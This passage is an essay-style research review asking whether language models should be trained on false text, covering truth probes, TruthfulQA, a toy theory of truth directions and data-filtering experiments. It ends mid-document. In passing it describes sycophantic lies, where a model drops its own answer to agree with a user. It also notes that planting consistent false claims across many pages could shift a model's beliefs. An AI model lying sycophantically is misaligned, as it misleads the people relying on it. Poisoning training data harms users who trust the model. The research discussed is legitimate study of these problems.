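# Should an AI Know Falsehoods and Misinformation It Does Not Believe?

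## What it means to know a falsehood without believing it

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, that includes errors, rumours, propaganda and fiction. Developers could try to remove or rewrite everything they judge false (truth-only training), or leave the false material in and work on how the model handles it. The choice depends partly on what "knowing" a falsehood means, since the word covers several abilities that a model can have separately.

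Suppose a user writes that the Covid-19 vaccine contains a microchip and asks whether to cancel an appointment. A model may recognise the claim as a rumour that has circulated since 2020. It may explain why people believe it, for instance because they distrust drug companies and governments. It may attribute the claim to the user, which means representing that this person thinks there is a chip without endorsing the idea. It may believe the claim itself. It may also assert the claim by telling the user that there is a chip. Most people would want the model to recognise, explain and attribute the claim in forming its reply, but not to believe or assert it. Truth-only training aims to rule out belief and assertion, and people disagree about how it would affect recognition, explanation and attribution.

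Here, a model "believes" a claim if it states the claim as true, uses it in its reasoning and keeps to it when challenged. This definition implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

In practice, a model can show one of these abilities and fail to show another. Someone who says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis does believe it, whatever the medical evidence, and a model should be able to say so. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on false beliefs. The models correctly confirmed a belief 80.7% of the time when it belonged to a third person, but only 54.4% of the time when the user stated it in the first person. Nguyen and Salim (2026) investigated why in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*. They gave ten open-weight models a statement such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do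 I believe that X?", where the right answer is always yes. On false claims, with ordinary verbs of believing, the models got 48.3% right. Adding an instruction not to fact-check the claim raised that to 80.7%, and an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. So the models could attribute the belief, but they tended to answer whether X was true instead. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, which might behave differently. The failure is still awkward for both camps, because it came from checking facts when the question was about belief, rather than from credulity.

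Belief and assertion are harder to separate, and philosophers use a standard puzzle to do it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means vouching that you believe it. Someone who reads the sentence off a worksheet isn't vouching for it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on both situations. When the models reasoned before answering, their acceptance of the odd sentence rose by 53 points if the speaker was reading aloud, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. Without reasoning, the rises were 40 and 15 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about certain sentences and were not reasoning about the speaker, although the results look like a grasp of the difference between repeating and vouching. Some of the models named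 the philosopher G. E. Moore, who described the puzzle, in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and the models' judgements as listeners did not match what they would say as speakers.

### Kinds of false text

"False text" is a loose category, and a rule that deletes false sentences does something different to each part of it.

An honest error may be one wrong date in an otherwise sound article, and deleting the article would remove far more truth than falsehood. Outdated science was often the best reading of the evidence at the time. Textbooks once blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress, for example, and a model that had never learned this could hardly explain why the discovery of a bacterial cause was news. Misinformation (false content spread without intent to deceive) and disinformation (false content spread with that intent) are the obvious targets for a filter, but the two can be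 identical word for word. A fact-check that quotes the microchip rumour to refute it also contains the rumour. Propaganda can pass through a truth filter intact, because a writer can mislead by selecting and arranging true statements.

Satire and fiction contain false sentences that nobody is asserting, so a filter that kept only literally true text would remove every novel. Keeping satire and fiction in the training data does carry some risk, because a model may repeat fiction as fact. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, it answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

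Some evidence links familiarity with fiction to steadier beliefs. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 statements that were neither true nor false of the real world before a factual question, and counted how often a model gave up a truth it had previously affirmed. Some statements came from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), while others used invented names that no model should have seen. Across 21 models, the statements with invented names generally caused more of these reversals, and models often gave up more than half of the truths they had affirmed. This favours inclusion only weakly, because the study did not vary what any model trained on. Dies and colleagues inferred familiarity from how they had built the statements, and a string of nonsense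 names may be disruptive for other reasons.

### Where a filter acts

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This objective doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Given the first half of a forum post that makes false claims about microchips, a model scores well by predicting the second half, including its false claims. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood given the training text. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

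Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Filtering happens before all of this training, when developers drop or rewrite documents. To measure a filter's effect, researchers run a filtering ablation, in which they train matched models with and without some class of text and compare them.

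Filtering the training text changes what a model can recognise at all, while post-training mainly changes what it says. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 revision of the test, reports that pretrained models without post-training score well below chat models of similar general ability. An assistant trained on text containing falsehoods therefore need not repeat them, though better answers alone cannot show that it no longer believes them.

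### Measuring what a model believes

The easiest way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask it, but the answer is weak evidence because it changes with the wording of the question and post-training may have drilled it in. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models and built more demanding tests of whether the models believed them. One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F.

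In some tests, the researchers checked whether a model would use the claim in indirect reasoning. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, where hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Neither task mentions the claim, so a model that only repeats it should do nothing unusual. In other tests, they checked whether the model would stand by the claim when challenged. In one, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

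The two kinds of test can disagree. Models that had the false claim only in their instructions used it readily in tasks but often abandoned it in debate, so testing use alone would have overstated their belief. Results can also be mixed for a single model. One model, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied that law to physics problems but could still identify it as false when the researchers asked for a critique of a text containing it.

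Behavioural tests of this sort can always be fooled by a model that plays along, so researchers also look inside. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. The researcher collects activations *h*(*x*) for many sentences *x* already labelled true or false, then finds weights *θ* and an offset *β* such that the score

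*g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *θ* + *β*

comes out positive for the true ones and negative for the false ones. The weights *θ* define a direction in the space of activations, the truth direction. One simple recipe for *θ* is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average of the false.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions exist and carry over from one subject to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the probes were picking up wording instead of truth by predicting truth from wording alone, which came out close to chance on most of the datasets. With training on size comparisons and testing on Spanish–English translations, wording alone scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing, and the published probes scored 0.97, which is hard to explain by wording. But the same analysis found that a probe trained only on "larger than" sentences scored 0.07 on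 "smaller than" sentences in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 0.55 in one with 70 billion. A score of 0.07 means the probe got nearly everything backwards, so it had not found truth in general in the smaller model.

Other tests find similar weaknesses. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered sentences with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered versions. In one Llama model, probes separated plain true and false statements almost perfectly, but the separation faded as the sentences grew less like ordinary training text, even on questions the model answered correctly. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of source material hurt probe performance, while a change of register, such as between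 technical and everyday language, left the probe's direction largely intact.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes treat falsehood as the exact opposite of truth, take the human label as a stand-in for what the model knows, and read only the last token of a sentence. They propose three states. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither if both fall short. Across 16 models, they found a distinct internal signal for "neither". A model trained only on truths might well hold the microchip claim in that third state, but a two-way probe would have to label it true or false.

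A probe result is therefore best read together with behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal pattern a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model. Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough, because many patterns would pass. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe that could tell most implanted claims from genuine knowledge, but it seemed to rely partly on how normal the text was, so its success does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the claims.

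### TruthfulQA

Much of the argument about false training text goes back to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on topics including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues designed the questions to be hard for GPT-3, and for 437 of them they discarded any candidate that GPT-3 consistently got right. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. These results are direct evidence that a model that is better at imitating web text can be less truthful.

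It is also five years old, and the pattern has not lasted. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the most capable models now tend to score highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, was probably already close to human level. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say in *HalluLens* that the test has leaked into training data, which may explain part of the rise in scores. They also judge that a common scoring method may wrongly fail models on about a quarter of the items. Some reference answers are out of date, including one that says recreational cannabis is illegal throughout Asia, which stopped being true when Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time. Anyone filtering training text for truth would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

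The multiple-choice versions are also flawed because a program can often pick the right answer without knowing the facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a two-choice version, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that six surface features were enough to pick the right answer 68.9% of the time. The main feature was the number of negative words, since true answers to questions about myths tend to say that something does not happen. The paper offers a cleaned set of 476 pairs.

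A limit that matters more for the choice between truth-only training and including falsehoods is that Lin and colleagues' test shows only what a model asserts. It does not show whether the model can say where a misconception came from or notice that a user holds it. The test counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that gave that reply to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues measure informativeness separately for this reason, but even an informative answer does not demonstrate either ability.

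### The case for each side

A simple argument for truth-only training is that a model cannot repeat, come to believe, or give a propagandist a claim it never learned. Post-training may stop a model from asserting the microchip story, but the story stays in its weights, where a clever prompt or later fine-tuning might bring it out. The model also may not need to have seen the rumour before to deal with it, since the user supplies the claim. A model that knows what vaccines contain, and that a working chip needs power and an antenna, could reject the rumour by reasoning, much as a doctor can dismiss a quack remedy on first hearing of it.

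The classic argument for inclusion comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that, since they have no good ground for preferring their opinion if they can't answer the opposing reasons. He thought they must hear those reasons from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who present them with refutations attached. By the same reasoning, a language model should learn from the forum post itself as well as from fact-checks, because the post shows which fears and half-truths make the microchip story persuasive, and a reply that misses them is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

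But Mill was writing about readers who had some ability to judge what they read. A model at the start of pretraining has none, and its objective rewards reproducing a text whether or not the text is right. It may absorb whatever it is trained on, as GPT-3 did with the mirror. A defender of inclusion can answer that Mill wanted both sides heard, and that a model also trained on the rebuttals can learn who says what and on what evidence. A large sample of the web probably includes rebuttals of a famous rumour, but the only pages about an obscure one may be false.

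## Theory: does a model need false examples to represent truth?

The pretraining objective does not depend on whether the text is true, so it is surprising that models form a truth direction at all. One explanation is that the text contains falsehoods, and distinguishing them from truths helps a model predict it. If so, training only on true text would remove the reason for the direction to form, much as some researchers suspect that removing toxic text blurs a model's representation of toxicity. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) works out this explanation in a model small enough to follow step by step.

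### Whether false statements cluster

The argument starts from the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, a guess that true statements in documents tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can assign a higher probability to the second, and so predict the page better.

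Ravfogel and colleagues checked the guess on a collection of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, roughly double.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the articles as news, but they come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of Wikipedia documents. The labels are a bigger problem. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, told their annotators to go by the text alone, so "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened. "The rebels never reached the capital" would get that label even if it were true. The check therefore found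 that events described as not happening cluster, perhaps because some articles are about failed coups and cancelled concerts. It provides little evidence on whether false claims cluster. They probably do, but the size of the effect matters for the theory, and this check does not measure it.

### What tracking truth is worth

The toy version of the hypothesis uses training examples of four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The tokens *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute, written *g*(*x*). Before producing each example, the generator sets a hidden bit *T*, which never appears in the text. With probability *ρ* the bit is "true" and both attributes are correct. Otherwise the bit is "false", and the generator draws both attributes at random from the full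 list of |*A*| attributes.

Tracking the bit helps with the last token, *y′*. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits. Consider first a model that has memorised every correct attribute and also knows *T*. It loses nothing on true sequences, and log₂|*A*| bits on false ones, where every attribute is equally likely. Its average loss is

*L*(with *T*) = (1 − *ρ*) log₂|*A*|.

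Now take a model that has memorised the same facts but ignores *T*. The best it can do is to give the correct attribute probability *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/|*A*| and every other attribute (1 − *ρ*)/|*A*|. When the list is long, the first number is close to *ρ*. A correct attribute then costs −log₂ *ρ* bits and a wrong one costs log₂|*A*| − log₂(1 − *ρ*), so the average is

*L*(without *T*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) log₂|*A*|.

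Subtracting one from the other removes the terms in |*A*| and leaves

*H*₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*).

This is the binary entropy of *ρ*, the uncertainty in a coin that lands heads with probability *ρ*. It is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.081 bits at *ρ* = 0.99, 0.011 bits at *ρ* = 0.999 and exactly 0 at *ρ* = 1. The benefit of tracking truth therefore shrinks as the share of false sequences falls, but more slowly than that share. Cutting false sequences tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, cuts the benefit about sevenfold.

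Suppose there are 512 attributes, *ρ* is 0.99, and a sequence opens by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The wrong attribute reveals that the sequence is false. A model that tracks truth now gives all 512 attributes equal probability for the next subject, about 0.2% each. A model that does not track truth still gives the correct attribute 99% and each of the others about 0.002%. The generator will almost certainly produce one of the others, and the loss is then 9 bits for the first model and 15.6 for the second. Such sequences make up only 1% of the data, so the difference of 6.6 bits averages out at 0.066. The rest of the 0.08 bits comes from the first model's slightly higher confidence on true sequences.

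A person asking questions would prefer the second model, because it still gives Churchill's nationality correctly after someone makes a mistake about France. The model that tracks truth starts answering at random, because an unreliable source would. In this toy setting, the training that teaches a model to detect falsehood also teaches it to imitate falsehood. People who defend including false examples have to assume that post-training can stop the imitation without losing the detection.

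### How much falsehood the toy model needed

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such sequences. Transformers are the standard design for language models and use attention to draw on information from earlier tokens. With *ρ* at 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. At that stage it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first claim was false. The truth direction appeared suddenly at around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. The probability of the correct attribute after a false claim fell at about the same time.

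The order makes sense given the mechanism found in a simplified model, where the attention was fixed and the weights could be read directly. When the model combines *x* and *y*, it adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised for *x* and subtracts a vector for the attribute in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel. If they don't, both remain and the combined vector is longer. Layer normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what is left in a true sequence, including the prediction for *x′*, and dampens it in a false one. The model has to memorise the fact before it can make this comparison.

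The truth direction formed later as *ρ* rose, but it still formed at *ρ* = 0.999, when one sequence in a thousand was false. At *ρ* = 1, with no false sequences, it never formed in the fully trained model.

The simplified model, by contrast, developed a truth direction from true sequences alone. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that attention explains the difference. The simplified model had to spread its attention evenly, so it always mixed the first subject with its attribute. When everything is true, the first pair is useless, so a model that can learn where to attend learns to attend only to *x′*. They show that the training gradient moves attention in this direction, but they cannot yet explain why a tiny share of falsehood is enough to stop it.

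Taken literally, the result at *ρ* = 1 implies that a model trained only on true text would have no reason to check a claim in its context against what it knows, and might not register that a user had made a mistake. But no real filter is perfect. If one false sequence in a thousand is enough, even a very good filter would leave plenty in the data, and developers would need far less falsehood than the open web contains.

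There are good reasons not to apply the figure of one in a thousand to real training. The toy model trained on 6.4 million sequences about only 512 subjects, so even at *ρ* = 0.999 its training data included thousands of false sequences, and each subject appeared thousands of times. Most facts on the web appear far less often. The two claims in a sequence were also always both true or both false, whereas in the Wikipedia check one certain-false event raised the chance of another only from about 2% to about 4%. "True" in the toy model just means the attribute that usually follows a subject, so a misconception more common than its correction would count as true. Entirely accurate text can also give a model practice in comparing claims with facts. For example, to predict an accurate history of medicine well, a model has to distinguish what doctors used to believe about ulcers from the real cause.

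### Signs of the same thing in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the predicted effects in Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it to complete facts about which language a person speaks. After two false statements of the same kind, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. They then steered the model by adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations to its activations while it ran. This tended to make the correct answer more likely again, even after false statements.

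So a real model does become less accurate when surrounded by false statements, and its truth direction plays some part in this. That fits the theory, but it can't show that the model needed false text to develop the direction, because Llama's training data contained plenty of false text and there was no Llama trained on cleaner data to compare it with.

Learning also looks different in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues measured memorisation and the truth signal in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout training. The two rose together over much of training, but the gap in the model's uncertainty between true and false contexts kept widening after memorisation levelled off. The signal built up gradually across many layers, and they found no sign that layer normalisation created it. They present the toy mechanism as one route to a truth direction, and probably not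 the only one.

Training may not move steadily towards truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed saved copies of models from two open families some obviously true or false statements. They then tested each copy on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During training, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which wins. If they are right, a model could acquire a truth direction and later stop relying on it, which never happens in the toy model's two phases.

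The truth direction also varies with layer and task, unlike a single hidden bit. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of several models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer, but up to the tenth they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. These early probes had picked up something closer to the presence of "not" than to truth. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of sentence correctly. Truth directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts, and weakened when the model had to count or do several steps of arithmetic. This is expected from the toy mechanism, because it compares a claim with a stored fact.

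*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that models have both general and specialised truth directions. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring to Mordor, but did little better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the categories at once did well on all of them, so some shared signal exists. But steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along specialised ones improved them. Ravfogel's successful steering of Llama used a direction drawn from a single type of fact, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that a model can represent truth in general without using that representation to decide what to say.

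Post-training can also change a model's truth direction, including whatever pretraining on false text contributed to it. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.74) than in its chat version (0.62), on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### A proof that truths alone are not enough

A separate mathematical result supports a similar conclusion. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. A detector reads true statements from the actual world, one after another, and must eventually settle whether a language model ever produces anything outside that set. They prove that no detector can do this for most lists of worlds, because a statement the detector has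 never seen may be false or may be a truth that has not come up yet. If the detector instead reads both true and false statements, each correctly labeled, a successful detector exists for any countable list of worlds.

This supports showing models falsehoods only if they are labelled as false. Web text has no such labels, and a developer could train on truths first and supply labelled errors in post-training. The impossibility result also allows the worlds to be arbitrarily irregular, but the real world has regularities that let a model rule out many statements it has never seen.

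### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The false attributes in the toy experiments were random, but real misinformation is often internally consistent. In the revised version of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random and consistent errors by training models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they all followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

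Whether a model appears to prefer the correct answer depends on how we measure the preference. The usual method compares the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. If half the answers in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among 12 wrong ones, a model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so it appears to prefer the correct answer even though it doesn't. Krestnikov instead divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the correct answer and all the possible wrong ones. A model that copies frequencies then scores exactly 50%.

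| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Usual pairwise score, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, a real but modest preference. Smaller models also spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores do not mean that they preferred errors. When the errors followed a single false rule, models of every size showed no preference. Those scores fall just short of 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability.

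The pattern held in larger models, up to about 3 billion parameters. The correct share was around 55% against random errors and 50% against one false rule. It fell to about 44% when the wrong answer depended in a learnable way on a visible digit in the problem. Krestnikov cautions that the 44% figure may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the false one, and models still preferred the correct answer to the particular wrong answer used in training. In one exception to the main finding, models preferred the truth to a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. It therefore remains unclear which consistent errors remove the preference for truth.

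An earlier version of the paper had a bolder explanation, which survives in the title, that models tend toward correct answers because truth compresses better. Under this explanation, one correct rule takes less space to store than many unrelated errors, so a false system should do worse the longer its description is. The main evidence was that the pairwise score jumped from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one. The correct share for the same models was 47.9% and 47.8%, so the jump came entirely from splitting the wrong answers. The share also did not rise in a second experiment, which stored more and more constants in a false rule, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

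The entropy argument does not show that a model can identify the truth when falsehoods are consistent. Suppose the toy's false sequences took their attributes from a second fixed list, in which France's capital is always Rome, instead of at random. Tracking the hidden bit would still save a model *H*₂(*ρ*) bits, but the bit would now record which list a text follows, and only frequency would distinguish the true list from the false one. In Krestnikov's experiments, models preferred the false-rule solution in 72% of comparisons when such solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, and in 90% at four to one. Anyone who can plant the same claim on many pages, as in the poisoning attacks covered later, can change that ratio.

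### Learning who is speaking

Krestnikov's models had no clue to the source of a solution, because the correct and false versions followed the same problem. On the web, style and setting often indicate the source. The persona hypothesis, which Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, depends on such clues. According to this hypothesis, text comes from many sources, or "agents", and the reliable ones share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model learns to group these agents into a truthful persona, infers from the context which persona produced the text, and continues the text as that persona would.

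Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A probe using only the model's activations on a TruthfulQA question, before it answered, could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning on truthful answers to some of the questions raised truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The training facts didn't help with the test questions, so something more general must have changed. Part of the change may have been a habit of denying things, which raises scores on TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though untruthful fine-tuning still lowered it to 31%.

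Their controlled experiment is more persuasive about the role of training text. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and agents who used one or the other most of the time. When some agents were reliable on every operator and others unreliable on every operator, the trained model predicted that an agent who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on a fourth, and that an untruthful agent would go on being wrong. When each agent was instead right about some operators and wrong about others, the model predicted that even the most truthful agent would get the fourth operator wrong. The training text still included the true meaning of every operator, but it had no group of sources that tended to be right together.

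Probes also showed that the model computed both answers before giving either. For an untruthful agent, probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%, well above the rate for answers to an unrelated operation. This is close to what defenders of inclusion hope for, a model that represents what each side would say and selects between them. It would also explain why a little fine-tuning has a large effect, since it need only change which answer the model selects. But these were tiny models, and each equation came with a token naming its agent, whereas real text rarely identifies its source so clearly.

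The persona account and Ravfogel's both require falsehoods to occur in clusters, but they differ on how a model spots them. Ravfogel and colleagues gave their model no style cues, so it could judge a source only by checking its first claim against memory. If real models rely more on style, as the persona account allows, they will treat disinformation written like an encyclopaedia as reliable and may distrust a correct answer in a carelessly written forum post. Joshi and colleagues admit that they do not know which features their models used, or whether those features are closely related to truth.

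On either account, how false text is organised matters more than how much of it there is. A small amount may be enough for a model to learn the difference between reliable and unreliable sources, so developers have little theoretical reason to keep a lot of it. Falsehoods that agree with one another are more worrying than scattered errors, because the models in these experiments partly discounted scattered errors but mostly failed to discount a consistent false rule. A filter that removed stray mistakes but missed a coherent conspiracy theory would therefore leave the more harmful kind in the data. Consistent falsehoods are safer to keep where the text makes clear who is speaking, because a model can then learn them as those people's beliefs.

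## Pretraining experiments that remove toxic, low-quality or dangerous text

The direct way to find out how falsehoods affect a model would be to remove only the false text from its pretraining data and compare it with a model trained on all the data. No published study appears to have done this. Existing experiments remove toxic text, low-quality text, or text on a dangerous subject such as weapons biology. They are the nearest evidence because they show how removing something from the training data affects a model's understanding of it. How much they reveal about falsehood depends on how closely it resembles what the researchers removed.

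The closest match is a fine-tuning experiment. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) took documents about particular topics, some written by people and some by a model, and removed the claims that a filter marked as incorrect. It then fine-tuned models on the remaining text and measured how often they made things up. The models had already been pretrained on web text, so the experiment can't show what a model would be like if it had never been trained on the false claims.

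The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) calls it impractical to filter pretraining text for truth by hand, since the text typically runs to trillions of tokens. It says developers instead keep pages that resemble trusted reference works, repeat the most reliable sources, or generate textbook-like text with another model. Even when reviewers for the *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) read only 385 samples from each candidate dataset, they could not always verify the longer or more complicated ones.

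A filter for "factual" pages may help a model by including more facts in its training data, as well as by removing errors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) attributes most of its model's gains on factual questions to augmented data and better recall in collecting and filtering text. Better recall means that the developers missed fewer of the pages they wanted, so part of the gain came from including more facts.

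### Quality and accuracy

Most developers filter pretraining text for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested whether quality filters also remove falsehoods, using a copy of the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter is a simple classifier that learns, from words and short phrases, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. A page scores well if it resembles the first group.

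They ran the filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (*p* = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets counted as high quality. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish many true stories, so the filter might do a little better on individual claims. But if it gave accurate text much higher scores, a sample of more than 17,000 articles should have shown a difference.

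The filter's scores depend on topic and style. Among opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" cut 5. On essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. The filter would therefore probably keep a long, impersonal piece of election disinformation, while it might drop a nurse's accurate forum post about vaccine side effects. GPT-3, which repeated many misconceptions on TruthfulQA, was trained on web pages that passed the original version of the filter.

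### Recognising toxicity and producing it

Experiments on toxic text show more clearly what a model loses when developers filter its training data, because researchers have measured both how often models produce toxic text and how well they recognise it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored documents with Perspective API, a tool that looks for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity, and removed those above a chosen score. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new ones.

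The results below are for C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages. All changes are relative to a model trained on the whole collection.

| Filter | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the least toxic text | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
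| Removes scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced the ability to recognise toxicity by about a twentieth on average, a trade-off many developers would accept. The recognition score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, a set of mostly subtle statements about minority groups, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a set built to defeat classifiers. The filtered models did worse even though they had seen labelled toxic examples in fine-tuning before the test. This counts against pretraining on clean text and teaching recognition afterwards, at least for models of this size and with this much fine-tuning.

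Having less text to learn from doesn't explain the models' loss of recognition very well, because a strict quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%. Longpre and colleagues do suggest the smaller amount of text as a possible reason for a drop in question answering that came with toxicity filtering.

Quality filtering also increased the models' toxic output by 7 to 11%, but it improved their answers to questions on most subjects. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher measured quality than less toxic ones, perhaps because of books, which combine careful prose with strong language and sex. So a page's measured quality is a poor guide to its toxicity, and the news articles in Gururangan's study suggest that it is a poor guide to accuracy too. Toxicity is also a poor guide to falsity, since an insult can be accurate and most health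 rumours are polite.

### When some toxic text helped

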